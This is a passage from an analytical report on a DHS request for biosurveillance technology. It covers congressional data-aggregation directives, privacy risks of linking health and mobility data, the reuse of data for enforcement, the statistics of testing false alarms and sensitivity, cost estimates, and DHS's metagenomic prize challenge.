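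In January 2025, DHS issued its own AI directive, which barred staff from relying on AI alone for law-enforcement decisions, according to FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*. It also banned "unlawful or improper" use of a person's medical condition in decisions, and unlawful or improper large-scale monitoring. The last two bans add little unless someone independent decides what counts as improper. The directive predates M-25-21, in which OMB told agencies to update their policies within 270 days, so a vendor should ask DHS for the current version.

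### What Congress asked for

Congress has been more direct than S&T about the risk of combining data. In the explanatory statement for the 2026 appropriations act, a Senate Appropriations Committee directive headed "Data Aggregation" requires DHS to brief the appropriations committees on current or planned systems that draw on more than two data sources and include information on US citizens. The briefing should cover each system's purpose, data and privacy safeguards, and how DHS prevents its use for "systemic, indiscriminate, or wide-scale surveillance".

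Congress wrote the statement in January, but the act became law only on 30 April, after a long dispute over the department's funding. *Public Law 119–86* (2026) adopted the January statement except for the parts on Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and on border security operations. The data directive still applies because it is in the part on the Office of the Secretary. The briefing was due by 29 July.

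A system that used even three of the RFI's 13 sources would meet the "more than two" test. DHS could still argue that market research isn't a planned system, or that daily totals aren't information on citizens. The argument about totals is stronger, and it gives DHS another reason to prefer designs that don't need individual records. The directive requires a briefing to the committees, not a public report, and doesn't prohibit any system.

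Congress also wants DHS to share more data. The same statement provides $2 million to expand a facility where researchers can use the department's administrative records. Congress told DHS in that passage to consult its senior privacy official and comply with the Privacy Act. DHS could have put a similar sentence in the RFI.

In its report on the 2027 bill, the House Appropriations Committee directed the Office of Health Security to develop "integrated bio-surveillance capabilities" for the non-military health records that DHS holds. The committee also asked for a briefing on record systems for employees and for people in immigration detention. The report's directions do not have the force of law.

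Watching for outbreaks in detention centres makes medical sense because people there live close together. The same bill would fund 41,500 detention beds, so an outbreak could affect many detainees as well as staff. But detainees can't choose another doctor, and the department that holds their medical records is also trying to deport many of them. The committee asked for privacy protections in a separate plan for employees' wellness services, but not in its passage on health records. A daily count of fever or measles cases at each centre would probably be enough to raise an alarm, and the centre's medical staff could then examine the patients.

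### How anonymous data can identify people

"Mobility data" could mean the airport passenger totals that NBIC asked about in June, which reveal almost nothing about individuals. It could also mean a record of where each phone has been, which may identify the phone's owner even if the seller has removed the name.

Someone who knew where a person lived, worked and took their children could often pick out that person's phone in a company's location records, then see its visits to a clinic or a church. Suppose a city of a million people has 1,000 districts, and the company records which district each phone is in. There are a million possible combinations of home and work district. If people lived and worked in districts at random, about 37% of them would have a combination nobody else shared. Adding a third regular stop, such as a child's school, would raise that to about 99.9%. The true shares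 would be lower because people cluster.

Linking data sources creates the same problem. Wastewater from an aircraft carries no names, but Customs and Border Protection receives passenger lists for international flights. If a sample from a plane with 200 passengers tests positive, combining the result with the passenger list narrows the source to about 200 named people, assuming the tank was clean before the flight. Health officials might need that list for a dangerous disease, but they probably don't need it for a routine infection, in which case the system should keep wastewater results and passenger lists separate.

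Removing details from health records can also make them useless for early warning. HIPAA's standard list of details to remove includes exact dates and most locations smaller than a state, but a daily outbreak detector needs the date of each visit. HIPAA allows hospitals to share a fuller version with dates and postal codes for public health if the recipient agrees not to identify the patients. A vendor that promises "HIPAA-compliant" data should say which version it means.

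Aggregation, or replacing records with totals, removes most of this risk when the groups are large, but small groups are harder to protect. Suppose a county reports 37 tuberculosis patients and gives figures for four of its five towns that add up to 36. Even if the county withheld the fifth town's figure to protect people there, anyone can work out that the town has one patient, and neighbours may know who it is.

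A health department can blur such figures by adding a small random number to each total, a method called differential privacy. In the earlier CUSUM example, a hospital's daily visits had a standard deviation of 8. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 would raise that only to about 8.1, so the chart would work almost as well. The same noise would make it hard to tell whether a small town had one patient or none. The protection weakens if the department releases many figures about the same patients, because an analyst can average out the noise.

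Even anonymous totals can reveal something about a group. If visits rose at a clinic that mostly serves immigrants, the total wouldn't identify any patient, but immigration officers could learn from it that the clinic is busy.

With federated analysis, a break-in at DHS wouldn't expose every patient's record, but an analyst could still learn about individuals by subtracting one count from another. The analyst could ask a hospital how many patients have a disease, then ask for the same count without men over 80. If the answers differ by one, the analyst knows that one man over 80 has the disease. The hospital needs software that checks each question against earlier ones, or staff who can refuse to answer.

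A data agreement that limits reuse might let DHS use hospital totals to detect outbreaks but not for immigration enforcement. Such a limit can't physically stop someone who already has a copy from misusing it, and a later administration may try to change the limit. It is easier to enforce in a federated system, where hospitals keep their data and can cut off access if DHS breaks the agreement, than after a hospital has handed over a database it can't take back.

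### Whether DHS would reuse health data for enforcement

The concern about reuse stems from how DHS already uses AI. Law enforcement was the department's most common use of AI in 2025, and ICE and Customs and Border Protection use facial recognition extensively, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The think tank New America warns in *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* that DHS collects personal data on a mass scale, and that unreliable or misused AI could lead to unfair scrutiny, detention or travel restrictions. Neither New America nor the Center for Democracy & Technology was writing about biosurveillance, so their concerns are a reason to ask about reuse but don't show that it would happen here.

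Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, provides more direct evidence. In June 2025, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid gave DHS personal data on enrollees in several states. Twenty states sued, and in August a federal judge temporarily barred DHS from using those states' data for immigration enforcement. In December, the judge allowed DHS to use some basic details, such as addresses, while the case continued. People had provided this information to get medical care, and officials then sought it for immigration enforcement. This is close to what critics fear, although insurance records contain names and addresses that an outbreak detector wouldn't need.

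Early warning can work on aggregate counts, without names. The earlier CUSUM example used only one hospital's total daily visits. City wastewater, airport passenger volumes and the emergency-department data that hospitals already send don't require names either. Investigators may need names once an alarm looks real, but local health departments can collect them under state law without giving them to DHS.

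Totals can miss links between patients, such as a shared workplace, and several of the AI methods described earlier work on individual clinical notes. Hospitals could run these methods themselves and send DHS only the number of suspicious cases. This would take longer to set up than one central database, and smaller hospitals might need extra money and staff.

Public health agencies already limit what DHS can receive. The ban on CDC passing the states' raw data to NBIC is a safeguard and may help keep the data accurate, though GAO treated it mainly as an obstacle. If immigrants think a hospital visit could lead to their arrest, some will stay home when they are ill. An outbreak among them would then be missing from the hospital counts until it spread to other people. DHS therefore has a practical reason to commit in its data agreements not to use the data for enforcement, and to let the states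 audit its compliance.

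## Testing the claims and moving from request to purchase

DHS asks companies about false alarms, field tests, readiness, cost and time to deploy, but doesn't require test reports to support the answers. A company can therefore answer truthfully and still reveal very little about whether its product works. DHS reserved the right to hold follow-up meetings and see demonstrations, where reviewers could ask for the details behind a strong answer.

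| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | "99.9% accurate", or no false positives in an unstated number of tests | How many clean samples the company tested, where and when it collected them, and how many caused alarms |
| Field testing | A list of demonstrations and customers | An outside tester's report on months of normal operation, including breakdowns |
| Technology readiness | One number for the whole product | A level for each main part in the setting DHS has in mind, with the test that supports it |
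| Cost | The price of a machine or software licence | Yearly cost per site, with the number of tests a day, staff, supplies, repairs and the cost of handling false alarms |
| Time to deploy | "Within 90 days" | Separate dates for the first site, full coverage and the point at which officials can rely on an alarm |

Few prototype makers will have all of this. A company that reports testing 400 clean samples but no subway trial has still given DHS useful information. DHS also asks about current limitations and what further testing would help most. A vendor that lists no limitations probably hasn't tested its product thoroughly.

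### Technology readiness levels

DHS asks for each product's technology readiness level (TRL) but doesn't define the scale. NASA devised the scale in the 1970s to describe how far a technology has progressed from an idea to routine use, and other agencies have adopted versions of it.

| Level | General meaning | Example: an air detector for subways |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scientists observe the basic principle | Researchers find a marker that distinguishes an organism |
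| 2 | Someone proposes a practical use | An engineer sketches a detector |
| 3 | An experiment shows that the idea can work | A test finds the marker in clean water |
| 4 | The main parts work together in a laboratory | A collector and a test work together on a bench |
| 5 | The main parts work together in realistic conditions | The same parts cope with dusty air in a chamber |
| 6 | A prototype works in realistic conditions | A complete machine detects killed organisms in a chamber |
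| 7 | A prototype works where people will use it | The machine runs on a station platform |
| 8 | The final version passes its tests | The model for sale completes a full trial |
| 9 | The final version works in routine use | Transit and health staff use it every day |

A readiness level applies to a product in a particular setting. A PCR machine that hospitals use every day is at level 9 in a hospital, but might be at level 5 in a subway. A system is only as ready as its least ready essential part. If a vendor combines that machine with an algorithm that has only run on stored data, the whole product isn't at level 9, even though most of the hardware is.

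The scale doesn't measure accuracy either. BioWatch is at level 9, yet DHS couldn't show how large an attack it would detect.

Military equipment gives DHS a useful comparison. *Field-based DNA sequencing delivers 'assays on demand' to the battlefield*, from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, describes a "newly fielded" portable sequencing system that generally evaluates a sample within 30 minutes for DNA and 90 minutes for RNA. The agency is also developing a handheld device that checks for more than 40 targets in under 15 minutes. If the device doesn't recognise the sample, soldiers have to prepare a new one for sequencing, which adds to the time already spent on the handheld test.

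A vendor that claims to be unusually fast should compare its product with these systems. But DTRA gives no error rates, and soldiers can tolerate more false alarms than a city can, because putting on a mask for an hour is much less disruptive than closing a railway station.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a system raises a false alarm on each clean sample with probability *p*. The probability of no false alarms in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. A vendor that has seen no false alarms in *n* tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

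The hypothetical 100-site network described earlier runs one test per site per day, or 36,500 a year. To keep false alarms below one a year, its false-alarm rate must be below 1 in 36,500 tests. Showing that takes about 110,000 tests (3 × 36,500) without a false alarm, or three years of daily testing at all 100 sites.

Finding no false positives in 1,000 tests shows only that the false-positive rate is below about 0.3%, so the network could still have up to 110 false alarms a year.

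The three-year test is also hard to pass. A system that averages one false alarm every two years has about a 22% chance of raising none in three years. If it raises one, the vendor needs about 173,000 tests in total to support the same claim, or four years and nine months at 100 sites. DHS should therefore decide before a trial how many false alarms it will accept and how long it will keep testing. Otherwise, the vendor will be tempted to explain away the first false alarm and stop testing after the next period without one.

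DHS could use BioWatch to evaluate a new PCR test sooner. The program's roughly 600 collectors produce 110,000 filters in about six months. If the laboratories kept part of each sample, DHS could run the new test alongside the current one and compare the results. This comparison would not evaluate a new air collector, and six months would miss half of the year's pollen and weather, but it would be much cheaper than building a new network just to count false alarms.

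The 3/*n* rule assumes that the tests are independent. One machine testing every five minutes would run 110,000 tests in just over a year, but all in the same spot. The trial would not reveal a harmless relative of a listed agent living in the soil at the next station. A vendor should therefore say how many places and seasons its samples cover, as well as how many samples it tested.

Software updates cause a similar problem. If a company retrains its model every month, a three-year trial would test 36 different models about 3,000 times each. Even if a model raises no false alarms in 3,000 tests, that only shows that its false-alarm rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

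DHS lists "replay and simulation capabilities" among its interests. In replay, the operator saves the raw sensor readings and runs each new version of the software on them, which might cut testing time from years to hours. The saved data must stay out of the vendor's training set, because a model can learn to ignore the particular false alarms it was trained on. Replay can't test a change to the sensor itself.

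### Showing that a system detects real threats

Testing sensitivity takes fewer trials. If a system's true sensitivity were 90%, the probability of 29 detections in 29 trials would be 0.9^29, or about 4.7%. A vendor that achieves 29 out of 29 can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the system's sensitivity is above 90%. With one miss, the vendor needs 46 trials to make the same claim, and with two, 61. Showing that sensitivity is above 99% takes 299 trials without a miss.

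A good system can easily fail the shortest version of this test. One with a true sensitivity of 95% has only about a 23% chance of detecting 29 out of 29. The longer versions are fairer to the vendor because they allow a miss or two, as long as DHS chooses the version in advance.

Twenty-nine trials also cover only one set of conditions. A system might detect a large amount of one organism every time and a small amount of another only half the time. Testing six agents at three concentrations would take 18 sets of 29, or 522 trials. If a vendor pools all the results into one figure, good results for most agents can hide a poor result for another. For an agent-agnostic product, the testers should also choose organisms that its developers didn't use in training.

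### What each kind of test can show

Laboratory tests are the best way to find out whether a method can distinguish a dangerous organism from its relatives. Testers can prepare exact amounts of genetic material, repeat the test hundreds of times and include the relatives most likely to cause confusion. But these tests usually use a clean liquid sample, whereas a machine in a station has to collect its sample from the air.

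A chamber test covers that missing step, because testers can release a known amount of killed organism or a harmless substitute and see whether the whole machine detects it. The machine can be much less sensitive than the laboratory test it relies on. In a hypothetical case, the laboratory test needs 100 copies of an organism's DNA, but only a tenth of the DNA that enters the collector reaches the test, so the machine has to take in 1,000 copies. If subway dust blocks half of the remaining signal, the machine needs about 2,000 copies, or 20 times the laboratory figure. A vendor therefore shouldn't quote the laboratory figure as the machine's own.

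A subway trial is the best source of evidence on false alarms and reliability, because the machine is exposed to brake dust, cleaning products, vibration and crowds, and ordinary staff have to keep it running. But the trial provides almost no evidence about missed attacks, because no attack takes place during it. A machine with a broken sensor would also raise no false alarms, so the testers need to check regularly that the machine still responds to a harmless test sample.

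Developers can use simulated data to test an algorithm on thousands of attacks in an afternoon, which helps them find obvious faults and compare versions. But if one computer model generated all the attacks, they share its assumptions about how particles spread and how sensors react. Meeting the 29-trial rule then shows only that the algorithm can detect the kind of attacks that the model produces. Someone other than the vendor should build the simulation used for the final test.

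The methods work better together. Testers could record a machine's readings during chamber releases, add them to months of readings from a real station, and test whether the algorithm detects them. The signals would be real, unlike those in BD21, but adding them to background readings might not reproduce how dust and organisms interact in the sensor. In any test, the vendor should freeze the software beforehand and not know which samples contain a threat.

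### Judging cost and speed

DHS asks for a "rough order of magnitude" cost, an early estimate with a wide margin of error. That is reasonable for market research, but the estimate still has to include the right costs.

Suppose a detector costs $50,000 and lasts five years, runs four tests a day with $30 of supplies each, and has a specificity of 99.9%. If each false alarm costs $20,000 to investigate, the yearly cost of one site is:

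| Item | Yearly cost per site |
|---|---|
| Machine ($50,000 over five years) | $10,000 |
| Supplies (1,460 tests at $30) | $43,800 |
| False alarms (1.46 at $20,000) | $29,200 |
| Total | $83,000 |

A hundred sites would cost $8.3 million a year, before staff and repairs. The machines account for 12% of that, so halving their purchase price would cut the total by only 6%. BioWatch cost about $127,000 per collector per year from 2018 to 2020, but that included staff and planning, so a vendor that claims to be cheaper should compare costs for the same items.

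DHS asks how quickly a vendor could deploy "if properly resourced", which invites optimistic answers. Installing equipment can be quick, as it was for BioWatch, but testing it takes longer. An anomaly detector also needs a record of normal readings, preferably covering at least a year if they change with the seasons.

Funding may also arrive late. DHS was shut down for 122 days in fiscal year 2026, a third of the year, and the House Appropriations Committee said the shutdowns delayed major projects. A realistic schedule would list the work that could continue during another shutdown.

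The Los Angeles Olympics open in July 2028. If a three-year false-alarm test at 100 sites began in January 2027, it would end about 18 months after the opening ceremony. DHS could still use a new system at the Games, but it would have to treat the alarms as less certain and keep existing methods running.

### What DHS has done since the request

By early December 2026, six months after the deadline for responses, DHS didn't appear to have published a solicitation, a contract award or a summary of the responses under the notice's number. It may still be pursuing the idea, and much of the follow-up could be private because it told companies to mark proprietary information.

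On 22 September, S&T's deputy under secretary, Julie Brewer, said that the government would make "large investments" in biosurveillance, according to FedScoop's *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026). Biosurveillance is now one of the directorate's top three priorities. Brewer said that S&T would hire staff for it within its Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency, which manages research projects, and would draw up research plans.

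Brewer emphasised combining the government's existing data and detecting organisms in "high threat spaces". This focus is narrower than the request, which also covers farms, food and water. It suggests places such as subways may come first, though DHS hasn't ruled out the rest.

New York is already a test site. Brewer said boxes in the subway usually hold about 16 detection technologies under evaluation. S&T's National Urban Security Technology Laboratory is in Manhattan, and state and local teams take part in the tests. Running many products side by side is a good way to compare them because they are all exposed to the same dust and crowds. The comparison would be much more useful to cities and vendors if S&T published each product's running time and number of false alarms.

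S&T is considering more sites, possibly in Austin, Miami and Seattle, building on its partnership with the Energy Department's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The cities have different climates, soils and plants, so trials there could show whether a low false-alarm rate in New York holds elsewhere, although three cities are still a small sample of the country.

### The money

Brewer didn't give a dollar figure for the large investments. The administration requested $754 million for all of S&T in fiscal year 2027, according to a Congressional Research Service analysis that drew on DHS's budget justification. That is $5 million less than it requested for 2026 and $12 million more than S&T received in 2025. The analysis doesn't give a separate figure for S&T's biosurveillance work.

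The research and development part of the budget request is $15 million higher than the year before, mostly because of projects in cybersecurity, infrastructure and national resilience. Some of these projects might involve biological detection, but the category is too broad to tell.

In the 2026 appropriations act, Congress moved $54 million of activities from the CWMD Office to S&T: $27 million for longer-term research, $21 million for developing detection capabilities, $2 million for technical forensics and $4 million for support. The CWMD Office also worked on nuclear and chemical threats, so only part of this money is likely to pay for biosurveillance. The $754 million request for 2027 doesn't include the transfer.

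The promised spending is also hard to estimate because DHS uses the word "biosurveillance" broadly. FedScoop says the term covers chemical and agricultural threats, and ExecutiveGov's *DHS S&T Augurs Major Biosurveillance Investments* (2026) adds radiological ones. A future biosurveillance budget line could therefore pay for radiation detectors. Until DHS publishes a figure and says what it covers, vendors can't reliably judge from the September remarks how much it will buy.

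### The prize challenge

The clearest step since the request is a prize competition for software that finds biological threats in metagenomic data from samples such as wastewater. It opened on 8 September with total prizes of $999,990, according to the official notice, *Ready, Set...ID the Biothreat Challenge* (2026). Entrants had until 14 October to apply.

In the first of the competition's three stages, judges evaluated written proposals. On 17 November, DHS named eight finalists, according to Newsroom America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists in $1 Million "Ready, Set… ID the Biothreat" Challenge* (2026). Three are university teams, from Rice, the University of Texas at Austin and the University of California, Los Angeles. The other five are companies: Aptive Resources, Convergent Animal & Human, Corvandi, Turing Biosciences and Valthos. Each receives up to $10,000.

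The finalists are now developing and demonstrating their software. Up to three will each receive as much as $75,000 and advance to the last stage, which has a top prize of up to $450,000 and a runner-up prize of up to $150,000. The first stage tested only proposals, so being a finalist is not yet evidence that a company's software works.

In its November announcement, DHS called the software it wants "super intelligence (SI) algorithms". In the official notice in September, it had asked for "artificially intelligent algorithms" to do the same job. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far better than people at almost every intellectual task, but DHS wants a program that only has to recognise threats in genetic data. Such a program may well outperform human analysts at that task, as much ordinary software does at its own. The new name doesn't set a higher standard for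 the contestants, and a vendor that repeats it in a sales document gives DHS no information about its software's error rates.

The final stage is a blinded validation, according to ExecutiveGov (2026), so contestants shouldn't know which data contain a threat. This is better evidence than S&T required in an earlier competition. DHS S&T (2018) awarded $150,000, half of a $300,000 prize fund, to a team at Boston Children's Hospital for a proposed system that would combine Twitter and Google searches with disease-monitoring tools. The prize was for a design that depended on data controlled by outside companies, and Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023.

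The blinded test's size will limit what it can show. If a program raises no false alarms on 100 clean samples, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, or about 1,100 false alarms a year in the 100-site network. DHS should include thousands of clean samples from many cities if it can, and enough samples containing each type of threat to measure sensitivity to each. Some threats should be unlike anything in the public genome libraries, since the competition is supposed to reward software that doesn't rely on those libraries.

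The programs must also attach a confidence score to each result, and those scores will depend on the share of test samples that contain threats. Suppose half do, and a program correctly learns to give a certain pattern a score of 90%. That pattern is nine times as common in samples with threats as in samples without them. In a real network where 1 sample in 10,000 contains a threat, a sample with the same pattern would have less than a 0.1% chance of containing one. Contestants should have to show that they can adjust their scores for rare threats, or officials will receive many false alarms with high confidence scores.

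Winning doesn't guarantee a contract. ExecutiveGov reports that entrants keep ownership of the intellectual property they bring, so DHS may need to pay for a licence to use a winning program. DHS could also consider programs from a similar competition that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, began in March. Entrants searched large datasets for signs of whether a threat was natural, accidental or engineered, and DARPA's *Bio-Attribution Challenge yields tools to define biothreat origins at speed, scale* (2026) reported the final prizes on 1 July. Running the best programs from both competitions on the same blinded data would cost little and give DHS a stronger field to choose from.

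### Buying in stages

Before DHS buys a system, it needs to write down what the system must detect, how quickly, and how many false alarms it may raise in a year. The request contains none of these numbers. S&T could use the vendors' answers to set numbers that some products can meet, but it shouldn't let vendors choose their own standards after seeing their test results.

DHS also needs a contract that it can leave. In its June notice about airline data, *Air Passenger Travel Data Subscription*, DHS expected to sign a one-year contract with four optional one-year extensions. The same arrangement would suit a detection system, because evidence on false alarms builds slowly. If 100 sites ran for a year without a false alarm, DHS could be 95% confident that the system would average fewer than three a year. That limit would fall to 1.5 after two such years and to one after three.

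DHS would have to make its first two renewal decisions before the full test was over. It could allow for that by limiting how officials respond to an alarm. In the first year, an alarm might only prompt a laboratory test. If the record stayed good, an alarm could later justify closing a platform while the laboratory ran its test. The contract should also give DHS the raw readings and the right to test each software update on them, so that changing the vendor or model wouldn't mean restarting the trial.
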